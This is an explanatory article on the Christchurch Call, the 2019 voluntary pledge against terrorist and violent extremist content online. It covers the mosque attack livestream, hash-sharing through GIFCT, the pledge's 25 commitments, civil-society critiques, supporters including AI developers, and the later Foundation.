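# The Christchurch Call: text and commitments of the pledge

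## How the pledge came to be written, and who joined it

The Christchurch Call (in full, the Christchurch Call to Action to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online) is a voluntary pledge that governments and internet companies adopted in Paris on 15 May 2019. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, launched it two months after a terrorist attacked two mosques in the New Zealand city of Christchurch and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The pledge contains 25 commitments: five for governments, seven for "online service providers" (its term for internet companies, such as social media companies) and thirteen for both together. Because the Call is not a treaty, the governments, organisations and companies that endorse it are called supporters rather than signatories.

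### The attack and its spread online

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist fatally shot 51 people and left another 40 with gunshot injuries at the two mosques during Friday prayer. Bromell (2021) recounts in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* that the attacker had prepared an audience beforehand by uploading a manifesto to seven file-sharing sites, linking to it from Facebook, and asking users of 8chan, an anonymous message board, to spread his material. He then used a body camera to stream the first 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live.

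Facebook's deputy general counsel, Chris Sonderby (2019), reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the video was viewed fewer than 200 times during the live broadcast and about 4,000 times in total before Facebook removed it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. By then, someone on 8chan had posted a link to a copy stored elsewhere.

Most of the harm came from copies of the video. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, of which its software blocked more than 1.2 million at upload. Some 300,000 got onto the site, and the NZ Herald noted that nobody knows how many people viewed them. The figure of 4,000 therefore covers only the original video on Facebook. Copies also went up on Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, and YouTube reported at one point that it was removing one every second.

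### Hashes and the earlier initiatives

The companies relied mainly on hashes to find copies. A hash is a numerical code that software generates from an image or video, and a company can compare it with the codes of newly uploaded files. Facebook hashed the original stream so that its systems would catch visually similar uploads. Users got round this by altering the footage. Screen recordings were harder to match, according to Sonderby, and Facebook added audio detection to find them.

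A shared hash database lets companies use the method together. When one member identifies a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database, and the others can look for the same video on their own services without receiving the file. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in July 2017, runs such a database. After the attack, Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch footage through it. The database held more than 200,000 hashes by September 2019 and over 300,000 about a year later.

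The method finds only material that somebody has already identified, so it could not have stopped the first broadcast. Bromell explains that because people disagree over what terrorism is, GIFCT also limited the database to material connected with organisations on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list, plus footage from attacks that trigger its emergency procedure. Christchurch footage has its own category, which made up 6.8% of the database in July 2020.

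The drafters credited several existing efforts, including GIFCT, in the preamble to the official text, the French Foreign Ministry's *The Christchurch Call to Action*. They also named the EU Internet Forum, a European Commission initiative; Tech Against Terrorism, which has run workshops for technology companies with GIFCT; the Aqaba Process, a counter-terrorism initiative that Jordan established; and the work of the G7, the G20 and the Global Counterterrorism Forum.

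None of this had helped New Zealand much on the day. Ardern told the NZ Herald that her office had been trying to reach YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft to ask what they were doing, and that the response framework then in place was "not well developed". New Zealand's internet providers decided on their own to block sites that hosted the video. Ardern applauded them but thought such decisions were too heavy a burden for individual operators.

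### Six versions in ten days

Ardern asked officials for options immediately after the attack. According to Newshub's *The Christchurch Call and the rise of tech diplomacy* (2020), they had some within days, along with a warning that Facebook, Twitter and Google would not be easy to work with. On 25 and 26 March she and several ministers met Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, in Wellington. Smith later wrote that by the second morning the group was discussing what a "Christchurch Call" might address. He also recalled that Ardern wanted to move quickly because the world's outrage would eventually fade, and she wanted to use the moment for something lasting.

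Choosing France as partner set the deadline. France held the G7 presidency that year and was already hosting a meeting of G7 digital ministers and a technology summit, "Tech for Good", in Paris on 15 May, about seven weeks after the meetings with Smith.

Paul Ash, a New Zealand official, flew to the west coast of the United States and found company representatives who were wary of the governments and of one another. New Zealand and French officials held the main drafting session in California on 1 and 2 May with executives of Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Amazon. It was apparently the first time executives at that level from all five companies had met together. The negotiators decided to keep the commitments voluntary, which made the text more flexible and let it apply across jurisdictions. New Zealand had little choice in any case because, as Ash told Newshub, "we don't have a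 big stick."

The text went through six versions in ten days. Officials sent out the final draft from airport lounges in Wellington and Sydney on their way to Paris.

### Civil society's objections, and Ardern's reply

Most civil society organisations had no part in this, but Jordan Carter, the chief executive of InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet domain, joined an informal advisory group in early April. In *Reporting back*, Carter says that he commented on drafts and that InternetNZ passed on the gist of concerns other groups raised in an online forum. According to Smith, some civil society groups also attended the California talks. But the first formal hearing came on 14 May, the day before adoption, when about forty people from research, civil liberties, civil rights and anti-terrorism organisations met Ardern in Paris. Carter chaired the meeting, which was called "Voices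 for Action".

Although InternetNZ worked closely with the government, it wrote in *Supporting vital voices to the Christchurch Call*, published before the summit, that the process was neither open nor transparent, and that it had chosen to support what input was possible. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, objected that governments and companies had developed the text behind closed doors. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call*, it added that the Paris meeting was about how to implement the Call and did not invite comment on its substance.

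The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, published its objections on the day of the meeting. Its *Our statement on the Christchurch process* (2019) says that the text was still under embargo, that the organisers had refused to share it until the last minute, and that some governments were still resisting any inclusion of civil society. The group regarded the process as a way for states to press companies into a predetermined agenda of content controls, and it expected the day's discussion to have no effect on the pledge. That forecast was right on at least one point. Participants argued against upload filters, software that checks material before publication and can refuse it, but the text released the next day still committed companies to measures against uploading.

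Critics also disagreed about who had attended the meeting. EDRi, the European network of digital-rights groups, complained in *Christchurch call* (2019) that anti-racism organisations and organisations from the Global South were missing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that also attended, recalled participants who worked against white supremacy. It agreed that the invitation came late, and pointed out that the meeting fell during Ramadan, an awkward date for a response to the murder of Muslims at prayer.

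Ardern told the meeting, according to EDRi, that consultation had been "sacrificed" to allow a swift process. She acknowledged that governments in a crisis use the tools they already have, and she asked participants how to run such a process better. According to the Internet Governance Project, she assured them that they would have more opportunities to take part. EFF found it unusual that a prime minister had stayed for several hours to listen to them.

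Civil society had only two observers at the summit table, Carter for New Zealand and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council for France, and neither was allowed to speak. Carter found this uncomfortable, though he thought Ardern raised some of the groups' points herself. The founders later added a standing Advisory Network of civil society organisations and experts, which had 44 members by May 2020.

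Ardern had some good reasons to move quickly: a summit date, executives who were willing to talk, and public attention that she expected to fade. Many groups also seem to have objected more to the process than to the result. Global Partners Digital (2019), a human-rights organisation, for example, welcomed the vast majority of the text but criticised the way governments had formulated it. Still, the drafters left out the groups most likely to ask what "terrorist and violent extremist content" meant, and the final text does not define it.

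### The first supporters

Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies supported the Call at its launch. That is the official count in MFAT's *Response to Christchurch terror attack and the Christchurch Call*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry, and the list in the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations* matches it:

- Countries at the meeting: France, New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia, Ireland, Jordan, Norway, Senegal and the United Kingdom.
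- Countries that adopted the Call without attending: Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.
- Companies: Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube.

Other totals circulated in the first days. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019), for example, gives 18 governments, which would fit if the European Commission counted as one. The list of eight companies counts YouTube separately from Google, which owns it, so there are actually seven.

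### The United States stays out, then joins

The most conspicuous absentee was the United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters. It declined because the text might clash with the protection of free speech, as DutchNews' *The Netherlands signs up to the Christchurch Call* (2019) reported, although the Trump administration expressed support for the Call's principles. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much extremist speech that other democracies prohibit, so an American government that promised to help eliminate such speech could expect a legal challenge. However, the text is voluntary and contains an explicit safeguard for freedom of expression. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, saw the refusal as a retreat from the fight against terrorist use of the internet.

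In May 2021, a week before the Call's second anniversary summit, the Biden administration joined the pledge that its predecessor had turned down. A spokesperson for Ardern, in Scoop's *PM Spokesperson Comment On US Joining The Christchurch Call*, said the step formalised an existing relationship, because the United States had been working with supporters on many of the same issues since the launch.

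No source settles whether the United States still supports the Call in December 2026.

### Later growth, X and the AI developers

The largest expansion came in September 2019, at a meeting during the United Nations General Assembly. Thirty-one more countries joined, along with UNESCO and the Council of Europe, bringing the number of countries to 48, according to McCulloch's *Christchurch Call*. The New Zealand foreign ministry's announcement, *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week*, lists 32 new countries and organisations instead of 33. The OECD, an association of mostly rich economies, joined in May 2021, shortly after the United States.

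Companies joined more slowly. There were still eight in May 2020, and twelve when the video-meeting company Zoom and the game platform Roblox joined. By May 2024 the official count was 56 governments and 19 online service providers, alongside 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society organisations. *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* gave these figures in announcing the Christchurch Call Foundation, the charity that now supports the work.

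It is hard to tell from the list how active a supporter is. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed the team that New Zealand had planned to study algorithms with. In December, after meeting Musk, Macron announced that the company would stay in the Call, and Ash told the NZ Herald that New Zealand's contacts at Twitter had said the same. No source establishes whether the company, now called X, is still a supporter in 2026. Two other founding companies, Google and Meta (formerly Facebook), sent nobody to the leaders' meeting in Paris in November 2023. Macron said "they don't want to play anymore", according to Witton (2023) in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*.

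The first companies whose main business is AI joined at the same meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic became supporters on 10 November 2023, together with the chat platform Discord and the video site Vimeo, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, had been supporters from the start. One worry behind the invitation was that terrorist groups might use AI tools to get their material past the companies' hash-matching systems, which had already been evaded in March 2019. It is unclear from the sources whether other specialist AI developers have joined since.

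## The 25 commitments, clause by clause

The Christchurch Call does not number its commitments. The total of 25 comes from counting the paragraphs under the three headings in the French Foreign Ministry's copy, excluding the indented examples. Luxon and Macron, the leaders of New Zealand and France, used the same figure in 2024.

Each commitment opens with a verb that roughly indicates how much the supporters promised. These verbs range from "implement" and "enforce" to the weaker "consider" and "acknowledge". "Eliminate", the verb in the Call's full title, does not appear in any of the 25 commitments. Leaving it out was probably sensible, since Bromell argues that governments could eliminate this material only through draconian censorship. None of the commitments contains a date or a numerical target.

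### What governments promised

The first government commitment is to "counter" the drivers of terrorism and violent extremism by making societies more resilient and inclusive, through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality. EFF found this a refreshing change from the usual focus on censorship and surveillance. The commitment is very hard to check, because a government could count almost any school programme or welfare policy towards it. *CIS’ Comments to the Christchurch Call* (Rajwade, Hickok and Peedikayil, 2019), a response from the Centre for Internet and Society in India, points out that single drivers of terrorism are difficult to identify and that its links with economic development are often counter-intuitive. It recommends that governments encourage research on the drivers and base national strategies on it.

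Governments also promise to "ensure effective enforcement" of laws that prohibit making or spreading terrorist and violent extremist content. "Ensure" is the firmest verb in their list, but the promise covers only laws already in force, so it requires more of countries that ban more speech.

Two commitments concern the news media. Governments will "encourage" outlets to apply ethical standards when they depict terrorist events online, and "support" frameworks, such as industry standards, that keep reporting from amplifying terrorist content. The second commitment is not meant to restrict responsible coverage. Bromell records that in March 2019 several British newspapers and Australian broadcasters used parts of the attacker's video, while New Zealand outlets concentrated on the victims. Australia's media regulator investigated and decided that findings against individual broadcasters would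 achieve little. It preferred to ask the industry whether its codes of practice were adequate for livestreamed violence filmed by the perpetrator, which is roughly the kind of work the second commitment describes.

The last government commitment is to "consider appropriate action" to prevent people from using online services to spread such content. The examples are help for smaller companies, industry standards or voluntary frameworks, and "regulatory or policy measures" consistent with an open internet and human rights law. A government could keep this promise by considering regulation and deciding against it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek wrote in *Two Calls for Tech Regulation* (2019) that the commitment "could hardly be stated more open-endedly".

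The wording is loose enough to allow severe laws or none at all. In April 2019, a month before it adopted the Call, Australia passed an act that allows companies to be fined A$10.5 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is greater, if they fail to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought the act could be one part of Australia's response to the Call, but said the Call did not resolve the criticisms of the act. EFF was more worried about the voluntary frameworks, citing the companies' shared hash database as an example of an arrangement that can restrict speech even though outsiders cannot inspect it.

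### What companies promised

Gilbert + Tobin judged the company commitments more specific than the government ones, and the verbs in the company commitments mostly support that: "take", "provide", "enforce", "implement" (twice), "review" and "work together".

**Upload and removal.** Companies will take "transparent, specific measures seeking to prevent" the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content on social media and similar services, including by removing it immediately and permanently. The word "seeking" means companies promise only to try, so a company whose software misses a video has not broken the commitment. The suggested methods are new technology, shared databases of hashes and URLs, and notice-and-takedown procedures, in which someone reports material and the company removes it.

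Sharing URLs helps in a case that hashes don't cover, when a post on one platform links to a video stored on another. The first company can delete the post but not the video. Under a GIFCT programme that Bromell describes, it can pass the link to the second company, which then decides whether the video breaks its own terms of service.

The groups that opposed upload filters at the Paris meeting argued that companies could later use the filters against other kinds of expression, and that early deletion destroys evidence (EFF, *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge*, 2019). The International Criminal Court and European prosecutors have used social media videos to bring charges. Rajwade and colleagues cite a count of more than 200,000 videos of human rights abuses that became unavailable between 2011 and 2019. Access Now (2019) added that in most cases a person has to look at the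 context before classifying a video.

These objections apply most strongly to software that guesses whether new material is terrorist. Matching a known file, such as the Christchurch video, involves less guesswork, although a hash still cannot distinguish an admirer's copy from a researcher's. The Call partly addresses the objection about evidence by making removal "without prejudice to law enforcement". But companies do not promise to keep copies of what they remove, and the phrase does not help human rights investigators who are not police.

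**Rules and appeals.** Companies will "provide greater transparency" about their terms of service. They will publish the consequences of sharing terrorist and violent extremist content, describe their policies for detecting and removing it, and set up procedures to do so. They will enforce those terms by prioritizing this content in moderation, closing accounts "where appropriate" and offering an efficient appeals process.

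The right of appeal extends to a refused upload, which matters because when software blocks a file before publication, nobody else can notice that it is missing. Rajwade and colleagues thought the commitment should go further. They argued that a user needs to know that the company has acted, which rule it applied and how long an appeal will take, and they wanted governments to protect the user's right to go to court. The shared database made matters worse. Emma Llansó, whom Douek quotes, wrote that companies did not tell users when a database match had led to a removal, and that there was no way to appeal against an entry. A user could therefore win an appeal at one company while the file's hash stayed in the database for all the others to use.

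**Livestreaming.** This commitment has the strongest wording in the Call. Companies will "implement immediate, effective measures to mitigate the specific risk" that someone livestreams terrorist and violent extremist content, including by identifying streams for real-time review. Even so, "mitigate" only commits companies to reducing the risk. The New Zealand journalist Campbell, in *Gordon Campbell on the Christchurch Call, and Lizzo*, considered it a crucial failing that the Call did not demand an end to Facebook's livestreaming service.

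It was not clear in 2019 that companies could do what they had promised. According to Bromell, a Facebook counter-terrorism official reportedly told members of the US Congress that the company's algorithm had missed the Christchurch stream because there was "not enough gore". Rajwade and colleagues called the commitment "unrealistic" given the software of the time, since platforms still depended on viewers to report an attack. (In Christchurch the first report came after the stream had ended.) They suggested measures that need no AI, such as limiting livestreaming to accounts with a minimum number of subscribers and slowing down sharing with a captcha test.

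**Public reporting.** Companies also commit to publishing regular reports on the quantity and nature of the content they detect and remove, with measurable figures and a clear method. These figures are difficult to interpret on their own because removals rise both when detection improves and when people upload more. The commitment does not cover mistaken removals, successful appeals or material that companies miss. Governments do not promise to publish their own removal requests, although civil society groups had asked for this before the summit.

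**Coordination.** Finally, companies will "work together", for instance by investing in GIFCT and expanding it. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* argued that the Call was largely vague and symbolic but might be worthwhile because it prompts companies to collaborate more. Douek feared that the Call would entrench an unaccountable system, because nobody outside the member companies knew what was in the GIFCT database and no independent body audited it.

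### The algorithm clause and its limit on disclosure

The remaining company commitment deals with the software that decides what users see next. Critics argue that companies tune this software for engagement, measured by things such as viewing time, and that this can lead people towards increasingly extreme material.

Under this clause, companies undertake to review how any algorithm or similar process works if it "may drive users towards and/or amplify" terrorist and violent extremist content, both to understand where they could intervene and "to implement changes where this occurs". They may use algorithms to steer users away from the content, or promote "credible, positive alternatives or counter-narratives". They may also build "appropriate mechanisms for reporting", which a range of interested parties would help design, but "without compromising trade secrets or the effectiveness of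 service providers' practices through unnecessary disclosure".

Campbell objected that the drafters avoided the issue through "extensive use of the subjunctive". He counted the uses of "may" and concluded that companies had promised to review their algorithms but not to curtail them. He also doubted that any independent watchdog could get past the protection for trade secrets and working practices. He mocked the idea of redirecting users, suggesting that someone who liked a racist video might be offered Noam Chomsky, and someone who liked Chomsky might be offered Jordan Peterson.

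He is right about the second and third sentences, which oblige companies to do nothing in particular, but a little unfair to the first. In the first sentence, "may" describes which algorithms fall under the review, and it widens the scope because a company cannot exclude a system by arguing that nobody has proved it harmful. The sentence also includes a promise to make changes. Its weakness is that the company carries out the review, judges whether its own algorithm is driving users towards such content, and chooses the change. The clause leaves reporting optional, and without outside reporting nobody else can tell whether the company judged honestly.

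There is a reasonable case for some limit on disclosure. Re-edited versions of the Christchurch video with changed digital identifiers were still appearing on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube more than a month after the attack. A company that published the details of its matching software would help the people making these versions evade it. Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their ranking systems secret from competitors, and they might well have refused to sign a voluntary pledge that required them to reveal how those systems work. The limit applies only to "unnecessary" disclosure, which implies that some disclosure is necessary, but the drafters did not say who would decide how much.

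The argument about evasion is much stronger for detection software than for recommendations. A company could report how often its system recommended videos that it later removed as terrorist, and that figure would not help uploaders evade detection. Douek describes a French government-commissioned report, published in the same week as the Call, that favored openness. The report criticized an "extreme asymmetry of information" between platforms and everyone else, which left observers able to point to individual bad posts but unable to prove a systemic failure. It proposed a legal duty of algorithmic transparency, with an independent authority that could fine a platform up to 4% of its global turnover. France thus helped launch a pledge that protects trade secrets while its own advisers were recommending compulsory disclosure.

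Rajwade and colleagues proposed periodic public audits of the algorithms that filter content, and an option for users to turn recommendations off. Henshaw-Plath, who was building deliberately small social media platforms in Wellington, told RNZ (2022) that companies' algorithms are considered trade secrets "but that doesn't have to be the way".

### What both promised together

The thirteen joint commitments are shorter on the whole, and several overlap with the company ones. They fall into seven subjects.

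| Subject | Opening verbs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Community work and redirection | Work with; develop | Promote community-led efforts against violent extremism; find effective ways to redirect users, based on "trusted information sharing" about the effects of algorithms |
| Research | Accelerate; support | Technical tools to prevent uploads and to detect and remove content; academic work on its effects online and offline |
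| Police cooperation | Ensure | "Appropriate" cooperation with and among law enforcement agencies over illegal activity connected with detected or removed content |
| Smaller platforms and partner countries | Support; collaborate | Share tools and hash databases with smaller companies; develop good practice and help other countries apply it |
| Crisis response | Develop | Processes for a fast, coordinated response when content spreads after a terrorist event |
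| Human rights and civil society | Respect; recognise | Avoid contributing to human rights harms and address those that occur; accept civil society's role in advice, transparency and user appeals |
| Follow-through | Affirm; develop and support; acknowledge | Keep cooperating and widen support; start practical initiatives that do not duplicate others; note that supporters may wish to act on other harmful content |

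The events of March 2019 most obviously called for a commitment on crisis response, since Ardern's office had struggled to reach the companies on the day of the attack. The wording is cautious. Governments and companies will develop "processes", and this "may require" a shared crisis protocol, so they could have kept the commitment without writing one.

The two commitments on redirection and research set quite different terms for sharing information. Information about the effects of algorithms is for "trusted" sharing, presumably in confidence, which fits the trade-secrets limit. Technical solutions for blocking and removing content are to be shared "through open channels". Openness helps small companies that cannot afford to build their own tools, but it also lets people study the tools in order to evade them, and the drafters did not explain how to balance the two. Rajwade and colleagues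 noted that nobody had yet assessed whether campaigns to steer users towards deradicalising material worked. They also thought it wrong for companies to decide alone which speech to suppress or promote.

Campbell reasoned that if large companies helped their smaller rivals, Mark Zuckerberg could more easily resist calls to break up Facebook. The commitment to support smaller platforms also has a practical justification, because a video that large platforms block can move to sites with few moderators and no hash database of their own.

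The civil society commitment is unusual because governments and companies use it to describe work for others. Civil society is to offer expert advice, work to increase transparency and, where necessary, help users through company appeals. According to EFF, New Zealand acknowledged that many rights groups cannot afford to take part on the same level as industry, but no one promised to pay for their work.

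The final commitment is the weakest of the 25. Governments and companies "acknowledge" that they and civil society "may wish" to cooperate on a broader range of harmful content, in the G7, the G20 and elsewhere. This obliges nobody to act, but it allows for a wider agenda, and Rajwade and colleagues warned of "function creep" unless supporters stated the Call's purpose clearly.

None of the commitments mention encryption. Campbell noticed the omission because copies of the attack video were spreading on WhatsApp, Facebook's encrypted messaging service, while Facebook's moderators were removing them from the main site. Companies cannot easily check encrypted messages against a hash database, and a promise to do so would have put the Call's aims in direct conflict with users' privacy.

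### The nine steps of the five large companies

On the day of the summit, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter also published a joint nine-step plan. Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019) gives the full text, and Twitter posted the list of steps as well. Each company would take five steps individually, on terms of use, user reporting, detection technology, livestreaming and transparency reports. The companies would take the other four together, on shared technology, crisis protocols, public education, and combating hate and bigotry.

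In some places the plan is firmer than the Call. In the plan, the companies promise to change their terms to "expressly prohibit" distributing terrorist and violent extremist content, while in the Call they promise only to publish the consequences of sharing it. They also commit to clear and conspicuous tools for reporting it, which the Call does not mention. On crises, the Call uses "may", but in the plan the companies say they will work with governments and NGOs to create a protocol and will set up incident management teams.

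The plan is weaker on livestreaming. The Call's wording is "immediate, effective measures", while the five companies commit to "identifying appropriate checks", which "may include" ratings for streamers, reviews of account activity and moderation of certain broadcasts. A company could identify a check without introducing it. The companies add that the checks will depend on the type of service, its audience and the likelihood of abuse, which is sensible enough but leaves each company to set its own standard.

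The plan has no step on recommendation algorithms or appeals. The companies presented it as an addition to the Call, so they were still bound by its commitments on both, but the omissions suggest they were less ready to restate these commitments in their own words than others. Douek found the nine steps "indisputably desirable" but vague. Wright (2019), in *Christchurch Call signatories pen their response*, noted that most of the companies already let users flag content in some way, and that this had apparently done little good after the mosque attacks.

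## Voluntary status, undefined terms and human-rights conditions

The preamble, in the French Foreign Ministry's copy, describes the Call as "collective, voluntary commitments from Governments and online service providers". States and companies adopted the text together, and no court or agency can enforce it. A government or company could join by endorsing the Call, without the ratification that binds a state to a treaty. The text contains no deadlines, targets or penalties, and it did not set up a body to monitor supporters. It also has no procedure for leaving or for expelling anyone, which may be why it is so hard to establish whether the United States and X still belong.

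Two of the joint commitments come closest to a follow-up mechanism. Supporters affirm that they will keep working together "in existing fora", and they promise practical initiatives "to ensure that this pledge is delivered". The preference for existing forums suggests the drafters did not want a new institution. Global Partners Digital wrote two days after the launch that the Call had no means of follow-up or monitoring, so it was unclear what would become of the commitments.

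### Self-regulation and the case for a voluntary pledge

Thompson (2019), in *Beware of geeks bearing gifts*, questioned whether the industry could regulate itself under a non-binding pledge. In Bromell's summary of the argument, the public sees little of what the companies do, a few firms control the software through which people find content, and those firms may monitor content selectively where stricter monitoring would hurt their business. Thompson cited Facebook, whose "shielded review" system had let popular far-right groups keep hate speech online despite numerous complaints, as the British documentary series *Dispatches* revealed in 2018. Facebook blocked the material only in April 2019, after the Christchurch attack.

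Thompson did not regard legislation as a simple solution. Large companies might welcome a law they had helped to design, because they could then answer criticism by saying they had complied with it.

EDRi complained that governments had avoided criticising the companies' business model to get them to sign. It argued that platforms funded by advertising earn more when they show polarising or violent material, so they will keep promoting it. Campbell thought it easy to see why Facebook and Twitter preferred this "pain free" arrangement. He dismissed the text as platitudes but conceded that its shifts between removing content and protecting speech reflected a genuine tension.

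The case for a voluntary pledge is that it could be adopted quickly and that companies could join. Supporters adopted the Call two months after the attack, whereas treaty negotiations usually take years and companies do not normally become parties to treaties. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who later became the Call's chief executive, defended the shared format in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025). In his experience, companies that set rules alone and governments that regulated alone generally got worse results for free expression and for dealing with the content. *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (Wolbers, 2024) adds that democracies cannot easily ban "lawful but awful" speech and that national officials cannot effectively censor material that crosses borders.

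Participation is a better argument for the voluntary form than speed. Several supporters would probably have refused a text with monitoring or penalties, including the United States, which stayed out of even the voluntary text until 2021 because of free-speech concerns. The argument from speed is weaker because Australia passed its binding law on violent material before the Call was adopted. The voluntary form mainly saved the time that many countries would have needed to agree on a binding text.

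### Leaders' meetings and progress reviews

Supporters arranged most of the follow-up after the launch. Their leaders met at the United Nations in September 2019, online in May 2021, in New York in September 2022 and in Paris in November 2023. At the 2019 meeting, which EFF attended, the founders announced the Advisory Network and a reform of GIFCT. The 2021 summit endorsed a work plan running into 2022. According to MFAT's *Christchurch Call Second Anniversary*, 34 governments, eight companies and 30 civil society organisations took part. The Call had 55 government supporters by then, so more than a third did not take part.

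The Governments of New Zealand and France, which founded the Call, began the first published progress review, *Christchurch Call community consultation*, about eighteen months after the launch. They asked supporters what they had done, how effective the Call was and where more work was needed. ICT4Peace, a foundation that had offered its views at the launch meeting in Paris, singled out the new protocols for handling terrorist and violent extremist content and the reform of GIFCT. In InternetNZ's *Christchurch Call Summit charts next steps*, Carter saw good progress but thought it crucial that governments, companies and civil society work together better. The founders compiled the review from supporters' own accounts, so it is better evidence of what supporters did than of whether they met their commitments.

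Some governments have also reported on their own work. Canada, for example, published an account of its contributions for 2022–2023. But at the time of the 2022 summit, Anjum Rahman, a co-chair of the Advisory Network, asked for government transparency reports that were "consistent and comparable", according to Scoop's *Christchurch Call Summit discusses pathways forward* (2022). The Call does not commit governments to publishing such reports.

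In 2022 the Christchurch Call Advisory Network attempted a more independent check by starting a pilot evaluation of a selective sample of governments and companies. *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023) covers this pilot, and its executive summary describes the Call as an influential "convening body" that can bring different groups together.

The Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) describes strong pressure on the Network not to publish its reports on how well member states were complying. The Network had surveyed supporters, done its own desk research and sent the finished reports to governments. Senior staff in governments and companies, who had not taken part in the evaluation, objected. The Network heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it in future and that relations with others would become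 "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members voted not to publish. The Internet Governance Project left the Network on 9 November 2023, the day before the leaders' meeting in Paris, because it thought the process offered only the appearance of accountability.

It is unclear how the 20-page report relates to the suppressed ones. Perhaps the Network published a general account and withheld its assessments of individual states. The Internet Governance Project is a single disaffected member, but its account is specific, and it credits France and New Zealand with good faith. A basic weakness of the arrangement was that the Network had no right to information from supporters, so it depended on the goodwill of the governments it was assessing.

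### The Foundation's money and powers

Until mid-2024 the New Zealand and French governments ran the Call's secretariat. That May, Luxon and Macron announced that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over on 1 July. New Zealand's public funding ended on 30 June. Ardern, who had been the prime minister's unpaid envoy for the Call, became its patron, also without pay.

The Foundation received NZ$3.72 million and spent NZ$2.25 million in the year to March 2025, according to its entry in New Zealand's charity register, Charities Services' *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. Wolbers names Meta and Microsoft among the companies expected to contribute, alongside charities. One philanthropic funder made a 12-month grant in December 2024 for the launch and a 24-month grant in March 2026 to expand the work, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call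 Foundation*.

The Foundation helps to "coordinate and support" the work of others, while leaders from all sectors make the key decisions about direction. In practice it works by persuasion. Ash told The Spinoff that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on X after the company cut its moderation staff, and that X removed copies when his organisation contacted it.

Wolbers welcomed the new funding model because companies that pay towards the Call have a reason to take it seriously. Her comparison with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions and where she used to work, is not very encouraging. Meta has given the board more than $280 million but has implemented only 71% of its recommendations. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community*, Badiei (2024), who had co-chaired the Advisory Network,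 was more concerned with control. She wanted the Foundation's rules to define civil society's role and to give supporters and civil society a say in choosing the board. Company money would be a serious conflict of interest if the Foundation judged companies. It does not currently do so, and depending on their money may make it less likely to start.

### Where the human-rights conditions apply

The preamble requires "all action on this issue" to respect the principles of an open internet and to leave human rights, including freedom of expression, intact. Eight of the 25 commitments then mention human rights again. One is the general promise to respect them, and another concerns civil society's advice. The remaining six attach a condition to a particular kind of action:

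| Commitment | What the action must be consistent with |
|---|---|
| Governments: enforce existing laws | The rule of law and international human rights law, including freedom of expression |
| Governments: consider regulation | A free, open and secure internet and international human rights law |
| Companies: prevent uploads and remove content | Human rights and fundamental freedoms |
| Companies: enforce terms of service | Human rights and fundamental freedoms |
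| Both: cooperate with police | The rule of law and human rights protections |
| Both: respond to crises | Human rights protections |

The company commitments on livestreaming, public reporting and algorithms have no such condition. Because the preamble covers all action, a company that cut off lawful broadcasts of a protest would still be acting against the Call. But someone who read only the livestreaming commitment would see "immediate, effective measures" and no mention of the limits.

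The omission hardly matters for public reporting, since a company rarely harms anyone by publishing totals. It matters more for algorithms, because a company can rank a lawful post so low that almost nobody sees it, and the person who posted it may never find out. The Call's appeals process covers only removals and refused uploads, so it would not help.

The general promise is to "Respect, and for Governments protect, human rights". This wording follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, while states have a duty both to respect them and to protect people from abuses by others, including companies. A government that fulfilled both parts of this duty would therefore have to refrain from censorship and guard users against wrongful removals by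 platforms.

The Call's wording on avoiding and addressing harm from "business activities" is also close to the Principles, but it omits most of the procedures they set out. The Principles call on a company to adopt a human-rights policy, look for possible harm in advance, account for how it deals with that harm and help provide a remedy. They also cover harm that the company did not contribute to but that is directly linked to its products through a business partner. Global Partners Digital found a larger gap in the five large companies' nine-step plan, which did not mention human rights standards. It considered this worrying because three of the five belonged to the Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry.

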